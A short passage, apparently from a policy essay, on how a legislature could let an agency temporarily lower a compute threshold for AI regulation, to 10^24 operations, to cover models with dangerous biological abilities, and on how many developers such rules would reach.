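A legislature worried about both problems could, for example, let an agency publish its evidence and then lower the threshold for 180 days, require only testing and incident reports from the newly covered developers, and require a vote for any longer or heavier duties. For the virus, the agency would have to lower the threshold to 10^24 operations. A run of that size would cost about $300,000 at 2029 prices, so even a temporary rule would cover many startups and some university groups. A rule limited to models with the dangerous biological ability would cover fewer developers, but each developer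 would first have to find out whether its model had that ability.
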